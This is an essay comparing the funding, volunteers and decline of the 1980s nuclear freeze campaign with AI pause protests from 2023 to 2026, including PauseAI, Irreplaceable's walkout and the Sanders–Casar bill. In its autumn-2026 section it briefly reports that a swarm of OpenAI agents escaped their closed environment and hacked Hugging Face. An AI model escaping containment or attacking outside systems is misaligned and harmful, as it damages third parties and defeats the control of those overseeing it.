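| 1988 | Median smaller peace group, annual spending | $6,250 | 2.8 | $17,500 |
| 1988 | Median larger peace group, annual spending | $85,000 | 2.8 | $240,000 |

Judging by these dates, the large gifts mostly came after the campaign had grown. The freeze won its first vote before Ploughshares existed, and the great New York rally took place three years before Kroc bought her advertisements. California is the main exception. Early money can also matter out of proportion to its size. The first year cost $40,000, and a single donor who gave that much in 1981 may have done more for the freeze than Kroc did with millions in 1985.

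### Staff, offices and volunteers

The freeze could start with so little cash because other organizations were already paying for much of what it needed. In the summer of 1980, its first steering committee had twelve members from ten organizations, including the American Friends Service Committee, Clergy and Laity Concerned, the Fellowship of Reconciliation, the Presbyterian Church and Sojourners. If each member gave one day a week, together they did the work of 2.4 full-time employees. At $15,000 a year per employee, that work would have cost $36,000, nearly as much as the campaign's whole budget for the following year.

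Existing organizations also supported the campaign locally. The Traprock Peace Center and the Northampton office of the American Friends Service Committee first sponsored the Massachusetts question, so the drive began with two working offices. The Quakers were also employing David McCauley in Vermont. The Foreign Policy Association (2012) counts staff members of Riverside Church, SANE and the American Friends Service Committee among the main organizers of the June 12 rally, so those organizations were in effect paying for part of it.

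Mailing lists also saved money. First-class postage was then 15 cents a letter, so mailing 300,000 copies of the Call that way would have cost $45,000, more than the first year's budget, though a nonprofit's bulk rate would have been much lower.

Peace groups' accounts understate how much churches and civic groups gave. Colwell and Bond found that some of these donors had peace committees with more money and staff than many small and medium-sized peace groups. About two-thirds of the smaller groups in the survey seem to have had no federal tax status, so a historian who relied on tax records would miss them.

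The largest contribution was volunteers' time. If the 300 volunteers in western Massachusetts each gave three hours a week for nine months, they worked about 35,000 hours. At the 1980 minimum wage of $3.10, that time would be worth $109,000, or about seven times the cash. At one hour a week, it would still be worth more than twice the cash.

Nationally, if the 20,000 volunteers that the St. Louis office claimed in March 1982 had each worked three hours a week for 50 weeks, they would have put in 3 million hours, the equivalent of 1,500 full-time jobs. At the minimum wage of $3.35, their time would have been worth about $10 million that year, or $34 million in 2026 dollars. The office had reason to overstate its support, and some volunteers surely worked less than three hours a week. But even half as many volunteers working one hour a week would have equaled 250 full-time workers, compared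 with about 20 on the national payroll.

Somebody also had to recruit the volunteers and give them work. A campaign that relied on paid canvassers would avoid that problem, but it would have to raise far more money than the freeze did in its first two years. Collecting 700,000 signatures in California at ten an hour takes 70,000 hours, or about 35 years of full-time work.

### Claims that donors created the campaign

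Conservatives argued at the time that the freeze was not a grassroots movement. Phyllis Schlafly, an activist best known for opposing the Equal Rights Amendment, wrote in early 1983 that it was a professional lobbying operation with money from supposedly nonpolitical sources. She described a "Monday Group" of 20 organizations that met each week in Stewart Mott's building near the Capitol. The group sorted members of Congress by their likely votes and assigned one to four organizations to lobby each of them, with four assigned to at least 24 members. Half of the 20 organizations were tax-exempt or had a tax-exempt arm, she wrote, and four had received federal money.

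Much of this is plausible. Mott, an heir to a General Motors fortune, bought the building for $375,000 in 1974 and rented most of it to the Fund for Peace, the parent organization of LaRocque's center, and to related groups. According to Poole, these tenants paid him $35,000 a year in rent and he gave them $50,000. The Monday Group's list also included large organizations with no special tie to the freeze, such as Common Cause and the Unitarian Universalist Association.

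But Schlafly was describing how lobbyists worked on the House resolution in the first months of 1983. By then the freeze had already won votes in nine states and hundreds of towns, so the Monday meetings can't explain those results. Any lobbying coalition divides up a list of congressmen, and the national freeze campaign was one of the 20 groups at the meetings.

The Philanthropy Roundtable claims more broadly that "a handful of major donors" and Ploughshares were at the heart of the movement. It dates the movement's start to Reagan's election and its first public rally to 1981. That chronology leaves out the signature drive of January 1980, the Call and the Massachusetts vote, which came before most of the giving it describes. The older foundation grants came earlier, but they had run for six years without producing a mass movement.

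The movement grew from both local activism and the work of national organizations. Facing South described its mainly grassroots origin as its greatest strength, and in Vermont and western Massachusetts the movement did start that way. But Forsberg designed the proposal in consultation with national organizations, whose staff sat on the committee that planned the campaign. Those organizations had only loose control of what followed. As of late 1982, most of the local groups were new, and many did not belong to the national campaign.

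The freeze fits the grassroots version of resource mobilization theory much better than the outside-sponsor version. Its early resources came from the movement's own churches, peace groups and volunteers, while elite money arrived later or paid for other things. California partly fits the outside-sponsor version, since a wealthy man financed the campaign there, reworded the ballot question and helped to lead the effort.

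### Claims of Soviet direction

Reagan went further in November 1982, when he spoke of "foreign agents that were sent to help instigate" the movement, naming the New York rally in particular. Forsberg replied in the Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* that Reagan had claimed only that Soviet agents had tried to infiltrate the campaign, not that they had succeeded. She thought his main source was an article in the previous month's *Reader's Digest*, which made only three specific allegations.

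The charge had some basis in fact. Peterson notes that the Soviet government wanted to use the Western peace movement, mainly in the hope that European governments would refuse the new NATO missiles. Poole reported in 1979 that at least two directors of a new peace media center, to which Mott had pledged $50,000 a year, belonged to the Soviet-controlled World Peace Council. Communists had helped organize the June 12 rally. A freeze also suited Soviet diplomacy. Santese found that the campaign's strategists had themselves listed Soviet proposals for halting the arms race, from a 1976 United Nations memorandum, a 1977 speech by Leonid Brezhnev and the 1978 UN disarmament session.

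The strategists used this list to argue that the Soviet Union might accept a freeze. The list does not show that they were promoting a Soviet plan, because American officials and senators had been proposing their own halts since the 1960s.

The campaign's priorities also make Soviet direction seem unlikely. Moscow's most urgent aim was to stop the missiles in Europe, yet Kemper reports that European activists complained that the American campaign did not treat opposition to those missiles as a high priority. A campaign under Soviet control would also have been unlikely to demand that Soviet factories stop making missiles at the same time as American ones.

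Edward Boland said that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviets were directing the campaign. As a Massachusetts Democrat he was not a neutral judge, but he was describing the findings of agencies that answered to Reagan. Harsch (1982) observed in the newspaper column *Who set off the nuclear freeze?* that Reagan was not the first president to suspect a sinister foreign influence behind a popular movement that got in his way.

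The freeze won its early votes with money that a few hundred people could have raised. Neither the communists' part in the rally nor Soviet approval of some of the protest explains those wins.

### From the rally to the merger with SANE

The campaign now had more staff and a Washington office, but it did not bring back the crowds. Supporters gathered at the Capitol on 7 and 8 March 1983 to lobby for the House resolution, and Schlafly put their number at about 4,000, half of whom lived nearby. She was hostile to the campaign and may have counted low. Lobbying a congressman on a Monday or Tuesday also takes more commitment than joining a Saturday march with a free concert. The contrast with June 12 therefore overstates how much the movement had shrunk, though it shows how few supporters were willing to lobby.

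Public support for the freeze had not fallen. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favor and 20 percent against, almost the same as six polls in 1982. In October 1983 Patrick Caddell, a leading Democratic pollster, still thought no other national cause could match the number of people the freeze had mobilized. If he was right, the campaign kept its base of activists for some time after its largest rally. The campaign could not have foreseen from the polls that activity was about to fall.

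Historians date the decline differently. The Macmillan account puts it after the 1982 elections, when the movement could not turn its popularity into policy. Peterson thinks the movement had lost its force before Reagan's re-election campaign. The article *Nuclear Freeze campaign* emphasizes a rapid drop in media attention after 1983, followed by Reagan's landslide over Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. The movement may have declined in stages, with crowds shrinking in 1983, press coverage falling soon afterwards, and hope of winning in Washington ending in November 1984.

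The campaign used some of its growing resources to set up a political action committee for the 1984 elections, alongside its education and lobbying arms. This was the last step of Forsberg and Sommaripa's plan. The committee gave supporters less to do than a town meeting had, because a donor can pay for a candidate's advertisement without anyone else taking part. It also tied the freeze to the Democrats, who, Kemper observes, wanted above all to remove Reagan.

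Peterson blames the campaign's structure for its inability to withstand the administration's attacks. The organizers were so intent on avoiding hierarchy that nobody had clear authority, and the St. Louis office could not hold together supporters as different as churchgoers and secular activists. Pam Solo, who helped lead the campaign, later gave a similar account in a book that, as Colwell and Bond summarize it, described power struggles, poor communication, charges of elitism and too many possible activities without enough direction. More money doesn't fix most of these problems, and some of them get worse when there are salaries and budgets to fight over.

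A tighter organization might have lasted longer but been less flexible. Colwell and Bond cite Suzanne Staggenborg's study of two women's groups in Chicago. The group that focused on stable funding became more centralized and bureaucratic. It survived and won some policy changes, but it narrowed its goals and became less able to try new tactics. The informal group did not last, but it invented new tactics and changed some of what people thought was worth demanding. The freeze campaign's loose organization had helped volunteers in Vermont and Nebraska adapt its argument to their neighbors, but it also made it hard to agree on what to do after the House vote.

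Money for the wider cause kept growing during these years. Kroc's spending and the John Merck Fund's first grants both came after the movement had peaked, but they went largely to advertisements, research institutes and policy advocates, so they don't show whether large grants to local organizers in 1983 or 1984 would have kept people active. The dates do show that funding for disarmament could grow while participation in the movement fell.

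The number of peace groups was falling too, from 8,800 in the 1986 national directory to 7,700 a year later, a drop of about 12 percent. In 1987 what remained of the freeze campaign merged with SANE, an older group that had already been through one decline, to form SANE/Freeze. William Sloane Coffin, the former pastor of Riverside Church, became its president. SANE's David Cortright had endorsed the Call in August 1980 but doubted that it would become a popular crusade among middle-class Americans. SANE's board did not decide to work actively with the campaign and distribute the Call under its own name until July 1981, after the first national conference.

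In 1992, Colwell and her colleagues again surveyed the groups that had responded in 1988. Among the smaller groups, median membership had fallen from 63 to 45 and median spending from $6,250 to $2,800. Among the larger groups, median membership had fallen from 1,500 to 1,000, but median spending had risen from $85,000 to $110,700, an increase of about 10 percent after inflation. The comparison is imperfect because many groups did not reply the second time and the Cold War had ended in between.

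Colwell and Bond expected that many of the younger groups would disappear and the older ones would maintain an infrastructure for the next surge. They name four organizations as the movement's core since the First World War. Two of them, the American Friends Service Committee and the Fellowship of Reconciliation, had helped publish the Call in 1980.

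## AI pause protest from 2023 to mid-2026

The freeze campaign began with Quaker offices, church mailing lists and peace groups that other causes had paid for, while the AI pause movement began with an open letter and one man who put his job on hold. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its more than 30,000 signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No lab stopped, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, announced his own AI company that July.

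Joep Meindertsma, a software engineer who ran his own firm, founded PauseAI in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, describes how he recruited the first members through an online chat server and weekly calls, after which individual volunteers started groups in their own countries. Fournes now runs PauseAI's global organization, and da Rui works for it.

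Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that only a handful of people came to the first protest. A year later, PauseAI held protests in 13 countries before an AI summit in Seoul. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* reproduces a Wired report that about 20 people, mostly young men, attended the London protest.

### From a six-month pause to a conditional one

The 2023 letter called for a pause that covered all the key companies and that outsiders could verify, with governments imposing one if the companies refused. But a lab that stopped alone would fall behind the others, so each could sympathize with the letter and wait for the others to stop. The letter's limit, set at GPT-4, also became outdated because several companies soon had better models.

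By 2026 protesters were asking company leaders to promise a conditional pause. Stop the AI Race, a group led by the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, wants the head of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab does the same. On the event page for its July march, the group told supporters that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2026 that he would be open to this. PauseAI's British branch made nearly the same demand in February. On its event page, PauseAI called for a "pause in principle", with independent auditors to check that each company and country kept to an international treaty.

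Like Forsberg's two-sided freeze, the new demand addresses the objection that rivals would race ahead. It is also easy to accept, because a company that does so can carry on for as long as any competitor does. Forsberg needed two governments to agree, while the AI protesters need every leading company in the world, including the Chinese ones, so Hassabis's answer committed Google to nothing in practice.

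Some people joined because of the new wording. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, and praises the demand as a clear objective that companies could conceivably meet. He also quotes a post from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, whose staff expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

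The groups want different things beyond that promise. PauseAI wants a binding treaty that would stop the training of the most capable AI systems until an international agency decides it can safely resume. PauseAI US, a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, was focused in mid-2026 on getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. StopAI, a small group in the San Francisco area, rejects a temporary halt and wants the government to close OpenAI and permanently ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. Pull the Plug, which Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken started in Britain in late 2025, campaigns against the harm AI already does and wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop it.

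### Turnout

PauseAI (2026) reported a crowd of more than 300 at the London march on 28 February 2026, in a press release issued that day. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* also estimated 300 at the peak, and gave Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, counted 100 people at the opening rally, though others may have joined later. Another marcher guessed 300 and was 80 percent confident that the number was between 200 and 500.

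Only Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account, differs greatly from these. It describes marching with "thousands", which no other witness supports.

Crowd estimates for the San Francisco protests also vary. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, local television reporter Campbell (2026) described "dozens" of people at the March protest, while another count came to nearly 200. Both may describe the same crowd, since a reporter who saw 100 people at one stop could fairly call them dozens.

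| Date | Place | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London, science ministry | About 20 | Wired |
| June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | 500 over the day | Pull the Plug |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Dozens to nearly 200 | Campbell gave the lower figure |
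| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Low hundreds to about 400 | Sloan gave the lower figure |

Even if only 300 people joined the London march, not all of them came to support a pause. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, wrote that his group and Pull the Plug each brought half the crowd. Another marcher, going by online sign-ups, estimated that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one from PauseAI. Miller disputed this, saying PauseAI had more sign-ups and many people supported both groups. On these estimates, between 75 and 150 of the 300 marched mainly for PauseAI, or somewhat more counting those who came for both.

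Pull the Plug gave the march something like an existing activist organization to build on. Lurken had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Global Action Plan, which was running protests against data centers that weekend, supported the event. Organizers had evidently reached people who don't follow the AI industry. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was in the headlines that week, but none of the marchers Transformer's reporter asked had been following it.

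The wider coalition also put off some of PauseAI's natural supporters. One marcher, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, disliked most of the speeches because he heard them as generic complaints about big technology companies. He said he would probably skip another joint protest with a group he disliked. A second complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. The New York coalition of 1982 had a similar quarrel and still drew a huge crowd. San Francisco's July march, which had a single demand, drew roughly as many people as London's coalition, but the two protests were four months and 5,000 miles apart, so the comparison doesn't show which approach works better.

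*Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* gives the best description of how people ended up at the protest. It reports that although volunteers put a lot of work into handing out flyers, virtually everyone had a personal connection to someone else who was going. Much the same was true of the Dutch marchers in 1983, but they had several hundred local groups behind them, while a new movement soon runs out of friends of friends to invite.

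### The claim that protests double every seven months

In mid-2026 Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled about every seven months. He called the growth very roughly exponential and offered it as evidence that a large movement was possible.

The table allows a rough check of Miller's figure. Growth from 20 people in May 2024 to 300 in February 2026 is a doubling every five and a half months. If only half of the London crowd came for PauseAI, the doubling time is seven and a half months, close to Miller's, and if only a quarter did, it is eleven months. All three estimates come from two small crowds, so a busy or rainy weekend could change any of them.

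When a critic questioned the trend, Miller largely agreed. He said nobody should take the specific figure of seven months seriously, and that counting a moving crowd was very hard. He said the February 2025 protest was unusually small because he was busy and put much less work into it, and that attendance always rose and fell with his organizing effort.

That last remark matters more than the growth rate, because if one organizer's busy month can shrink a protest, then the size of these protests partly reflects how much work went into organizing them. The remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, since Miller may work hardest on the protests he expects to go well, and he had a reason to tell donors that organizing works. He also reported having only about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people who would usually turn up when asked.

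### Budgets and staff

Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 since 2023, across more than 15 countries. That is about $200,000 a year. The freeze's national office had $144,000 in today's money in its first year, but the freeze could also rely on the staff of older organizations. Longterm Wiki gives a higher total of $715,000 raised by December 2025, which may include money that PauseAI US raised separately, since the wiki lists that group as a PauseAI chapter.

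For most of its existence PauseAI had almost no paid staff. It had hired two contractors by mid-2025, and Fournes worked for it full time for two years without pay. In December 2025 it changed to a professional structure, with Fournes as chief executive, directors for organizing and communications, and several paid organizers in different countries. It didn't have enough money to sustain this, and in June 2026 its leaders said their funds would run out in October. A donation soon afterwards added about two months. The leaders said they needed $300,000 a year to survive, and could carry out their expansion plan with about $1 million and go much further with $3.5 million.

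The British branch was in more immediate trouble. The global organization had paid all of the branch's costs, about £100,000 a year, but that support was due to end on 30 June 2026. Miller's public appeal had raised about £5,000 by June, enough for 18 days. Four months after helping organize the largest AI protest in Britain, the branch did not know how it would pay its staff that summer.

PauseAI US had faced a similar problem in November 2024, when Elmore (2024), in *AMA*, told potential donors that the group had money only until the end of December because it had received nothing in a main grant round it was counting on. A movement that has to raise its next few months' wages will struggle to plan a march a year ahead. Some of the work would continue even without funding. A director of PauseAI Australia said his chapter did not depend on the global organization's money, and the global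 leaders had a plan to go back to relying on volunteers.

The leaders told donors that a lack of money, not of willing people, was holding them back. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, more than the organization could take in, although some chapters had room. In their first coordinated campaign, twelve chapters got supporters to send thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries. Fournes was more than 80 percent confident that, with ten times the resources, the organization would build a large and effective movement in under two years.

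The applications suggest that PauseAI could grow with more staff. But 200 a month across 15 countries is about 13 per country each month, and these applicants found the group on their own, so they are probably keener than people an organizer would have to seek out. The figures are evidence that hundreds or a few thousand more people would take part, but not that hundreds of thousands would.

The appeal also started an argument about PauseAI's past. Da Rui and Fournes had left PauseAI US out of their history, except to note that it was a separate organization with different leaders. Dave Kasten, a critic within the AI safety community, replied that donors could not judge PauseAI without knowing what the American group did, and that the history was neither complete nor candid without explaining how the two groups had developed together. He objected most to Elmore's personal attacks on him and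 others on social media, which he said he had asked both organizations to oppose. An employee of PauseAI US defended her for confronting people who work at AI companies.

Da Rui answered that the shared history was not central to the post and that PauseAI would write more about it, then left the matter for Fournes to address after his leave. Kasten still thought PauseAI US was worth supporting for donors who shared its values. PauseAI was asking this community for money, though the quarrel probably concerned few people outside it.

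Another commenter corrected a claim more relevant to demand for a pause. Da Rui and Fournes had written that people who joined the London march because they were worried about present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the discussion meeting. The commenter, who was there, didn't see people converge on anything. Each table listed its concerns and somebody read out the lists. The organizing groups had decided to call for a pause before the march began, so the meeting is not evidence that marchers with other worries came to support one.

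### Support for a pause and its salience

Far more people support a pause than have marched for one. In April 2023, just after the open letter, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause in several wordings and found 58 to 61 percent in favor. The same month, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 2,444 American adults a more neutral question and estimated that 51 percent supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that 64 percent of Americans thought companies should not build superhuman AI until scientists could show it was safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute was not neutral, since it had published the 2023 letter. The questions were also worded differently, so these polls can't be used to tell whether support grew.

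AI ranked much lower when pollsters asked people what worried them. In the Rethink Priorities survey, about 72 percent said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and they thought nuclear war and climate change were more likely than AI to cause human extinction. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and through 2025 hardly anyone said AI. Many people who favored a pause in 2023 must have given the subject little thought before pollsters asked about it.

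Campaigners saw the same gap when they lobbied politicians. A PauseAI Australia volunteer had read surveys in which four-fifths of people were concerned about AI's harms, and was baffled when a politician's staff said no constituent had ever raised the issue. Staff may say that to end a meeting, but Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI, also told the group she needed more public support before she could act.

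Salience may also depend on which danger campaigners talk about. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to research that Transformer saw early in 2026. A PauseAI leader in Australia estimated that about half of the people who joined his group cared much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances.

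A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, responded to PauseAI's fundraising appeal by citing a CeSIA survey in which people agreed on the need to slow down or pause. He wondered why those people did not want to associate with PauseAI, and noted that the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence had attracted far more support. PauseAI replied that signing a statement is a shallower commitment than joining a group, and that the survey showed some people were waiting for somebody to organize them. The survey results are consistent with both interpretations.

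### The pledge to march if 100,000 others do

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. On the book's website, they ask readers to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it.

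If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence* says that a large march can be very powerful, while a small one can send the wrong message. If pledges reach the target, the organizers will set a date and aim to give at least a month's notice. Otherwise, they will put their effort into something else. This addresses Klandermans's problem of people staying home because they expect a small crowd, since nobody who pledges risks being one of only 300 marchers.

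By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1 percent of the target, and 1,896 had signed up for notices. The number of pledges is several times the turnout at any AI pause march, but it is small for a promise that takes effect only once 100,000 people have made it. Demand may be low even among readers of the book. It is also possible that hardly anyone knew about the pledge, since a web page reaches mainly people who are already looking for it. Distance may also have discouraged people, since most of them live far from Washington.

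Reaching the target would not guarantee a crowd of 100,000 either. About three in ten people who intended to sign the Dutch missile petition never did, and travelling to Washington is much harder than signing a petition. Some who went would bring friends who had not pledged, making up part of the loss. The May count was also taken before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so it cannot show whether alarming news makes people more willing to commit.

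## The Freeze AI campaign and the autumn of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the closed environment where the company was running them. They hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

People inside the companies then began to speak out. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." He warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The same day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a campaign web page, collects these statements along with one from Dario Amodei, the head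 of Anthropic, who wrote on 12 September that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to *Open Thread 451*, a weekly post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him that they should "pace the frontier."

David Meyer links this kind of public split among experts to the growth of nuclear protest. The best-known dissenters in 1982 were former officials, while those in 2026 included people who still worked at AI companies. Even the heads of those companies were asking for a slowdown. If Meyer is right, protest should have become easier to organize that autumn.

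### Volunteers and polls

The Guardian reported in early October that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups had grown sharply. After the Hugging Face incident they doubled to about 100 a week, and in the week of Coxon's warning they reached 681. The Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted the article as *Pull the plug*. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, on the Croatian education site srednja.hr, credits the Guardian with the same figures.

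A doubling to 100 implies about 50 sign-ups a week beforehand, which matches the 200 a month that PauseAI had reported in June. The 681 sign-ups were therefore nearly fourteen times the usual number. That was a spike, since the Guardian described the increase over August and September as fourfold. If that was the average, about 1,700 people signed up in two months across the 17 countries where PauseAI has groups. The freeze campaign claimed 20,000 volunteers in one country in March 1982, but its office counted people already working, while PauseAI counted people who had filled in a form.

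Most of these people probably joined without anyone asking them, so the figures are good evidence that frightening news makes people willing to join. But PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of Coxon's warning, and some of the 681 may have heard of it that way. Joseph Miller told the Guardian that handing out flyers outside Brixton station in London had never been easier, and that someone came over to talk every few minutes. People told him they worried about children losing the ability to think and about sloppy work at the office. Young people more often mentioned AI "killing everyone".

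Campaigns against the data centers that run AI were growing too. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity about a hundred years old and better known for defending green belt land, told the Guardian that its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000. At least 21 data centers are planned in Scotland. Signing up as a supporter takes less commitment than volunteering, but this regional charity gained about twice as many supporters as the number of volunteers PauseAI gained worldwide in two months.

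The polls moved too, though the evidence is second-hand. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a newsletter post from around the start of October, Zvi quotes the Democratic pollster David Shor, who found that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Eighty percent of voters thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years, and 64 percent thought it was at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet when Shor ranked 39 issues by importance to voters, AI came 22nd, about level with crime.

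The same post repeats a claim that nearly eight in ten Americans want to slow or stop AI development, which comes from a social media post by the betting site Polymarket that did not name the pollster. If the claim is right, support for a slowdown is at least as high as support for the nuclear freeze ever was, although slowing is much easier to agree to than a halt. Zvi doubted that the full shift in opinion would survive an adjustment for salience, meaning how much the issue matters to people. In late November, *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, still described large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia who thought AI was advancing dangerously fast but did not yet consider it extremely important.

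Even Americans who cared had trouble finding a group to join. Astral Codex Ten reported in September that PauseAI's global and American organizations had recently split acrimoniously. An American could ask the global organization when it would expand into the United States, put up with the American one, or join Stop the AI Race. The blogger said he was still looking for a good answer for readers who were not founders, mathematicians or AI company employees.

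In the same post he relayed an offer from Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, of up to $20 million each for new organizations. The money was for technical safety research and the infrastructure around it. In June PauseAI had said it needed $300,000 a year to survive.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Sanders said it was irresponsible for society to let companies make their products even more advanced. The bill came five days before Coxon's warning, so it can't have been a response to it. Zvi reports that Casar became worried about extinction from reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

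The nuclear freeze reached the Senate only after most Vermont towns had voted for it, and it arrived as a nonbinding resolution with sponsors from both parties. Sanders and Casar, both from the left, proposed a law when no AI pause protest had drawn more than a few hundred people. Without a large movement behind the bill, members of Congress have little reason to fear voting against it, but organizers now have a specific proposal to ask them about.

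Interest in Congress extended beyond the left. Nate Soares, the coauthor of the book Casar had read, told New York magazine's Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, a meeting he had planned with one representative drew about six, who asked how much time was left and what they should do. A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on rogue AI agents. According to one viewer, members of both parties at the hearing wanted new legislation and much stricter liability for AI companies.

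These responses could help a movement by making its worries respectable. On Meyer's view, they could also weaken it, because a promise from company heads to "pace the frontier" might reassure people as the test ban treaty did in 1963.

### Irreplaceable

Irreplaceable, the group that organized the largest American AI protest of the autumn, launched in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) says the group's founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* dates the launch to 28 August and says the staff included veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org.

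Protos is hostile to the campaign, which it presents as a project of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. It says the group was paying student organizers $2,000 a week and did not disclose its donors. Jeremy Ornstein, an Irreplaceable strategist, also worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship had said Irreplaceable originated there. The work was ordinary campus organizing. Each organizer was to cover about a dozen colleges, contact large numbers of students, form political partnerships and recruit people who make online videos. The goal was walkouts at more than 100 colleges.

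On these terms, covering 100 colleges at a dozen each takes nine organizers. Paying them $2,000 a week from the launch to 20 October would cost roughly $135,000, close to the first-year budget of the freeze's national office in today's money. The true figure may be lower because Irreplaceable probably hired some organizers later, but the estimate excludes senior staff, travel and advertising.

One critic quoted by Protos called this astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign that pretends to be a popular one. Phyllis Schlafly said much the same about the freeze in 1983. The charge has more force here, because the freeze won its first votes before much elite money arrived, while Irreplaceable hired organizers before it had a crowd. That is close to what the outside-sponsor version of resource mobilization theory describes. Formosa Deportiva found that tech insiders were funding several of the campaigns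 to slow AI, and that Pull the Plug's anonymous backer worked in the AI industry. Paid organizers can still find people who sincerely agree with them, but the number they recruit depends more on the budget than it would in a volunteer campaign.

The group also had help from older organizations. It listed 18 partners for the walkout, including Sunrise Movement, Women's March, Public Citizen, National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch. Only three of the 18, Stop the AI Race, Evitable and Humans in Control, clearly focus on AI. The rest bring members recruited for other causes, as the Quakers and SANE did for the freeze. But the June 12 coalition had 130 member organizations, and churches supplied many of its marchers, while none of the 18 walkout partners is obviously a church or religious group.

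Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced another alliance on 15 September, made up of technology, research, investment and philanthropic organizations and movement builders. The alliance is another sign that organizing was growing at the same time as alarm.

Irreplaceable sums up its demands as "a say, a stake, a slowdown":

- A say means that ordinary Americans, not companies, should decide how and where people use AI.
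- A stake means that the economy should work for everyone rather than for AI companies and their executives.
- A slowdown means preventing the development of AI systems that could threaten human existence.

For the walkout, the group combined these into one demand, to freeze AI development until the public has a say in it, a share of the benefits and protection from catastrophic risks. Forsberg's freeze applied to both sides, but none of these three conditions concerns other countries, so voters worried about China could object. Shor found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI even after he reminded people of the risk from China, so the omission may hurt the campaign less than it would have in 1980.

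In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable aims to build a base of "millions of people" in 2026, bring together workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders in 2027, make AI an issue in the 2028 election, press a new president and Congress to act in 2029, and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. Forsberg and Sommaripa's plan started with existing organizations, whereas Irreplaceable wants millions of individuals first and the full coalition a year later. The timetable is also odd for people who want to freeze AI now, especially if Coxon is right that everyone could be dead by 2030.

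The group openly invokes the nuclear freeze, as did Lovely (2026) in *Freeze AI!*, published in The Nation on 25 September. According to Irreplaceable's walkout page, experts called the freeze naive, a million people filled Central Park, and the superpowers then "stepped back from the brink." The page adds, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn." The Central Park demonstration, held on Saturday, 12 June 1982, was not a walkout, and a million is the highest of the usual estimates of its size. The photograph beside the text shows marchers in New York on the fortieth anniversary.

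### The walkout of 20 October

The walkout took place on a Tuesday, six weeks after Coxon's warning. KQED reported that activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses, and other outlets said "more than 50." The figure probably comes from the organizers, since Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* named Irreplaceable as its only source. The organizers had first aimed for about twice that number of colleges.

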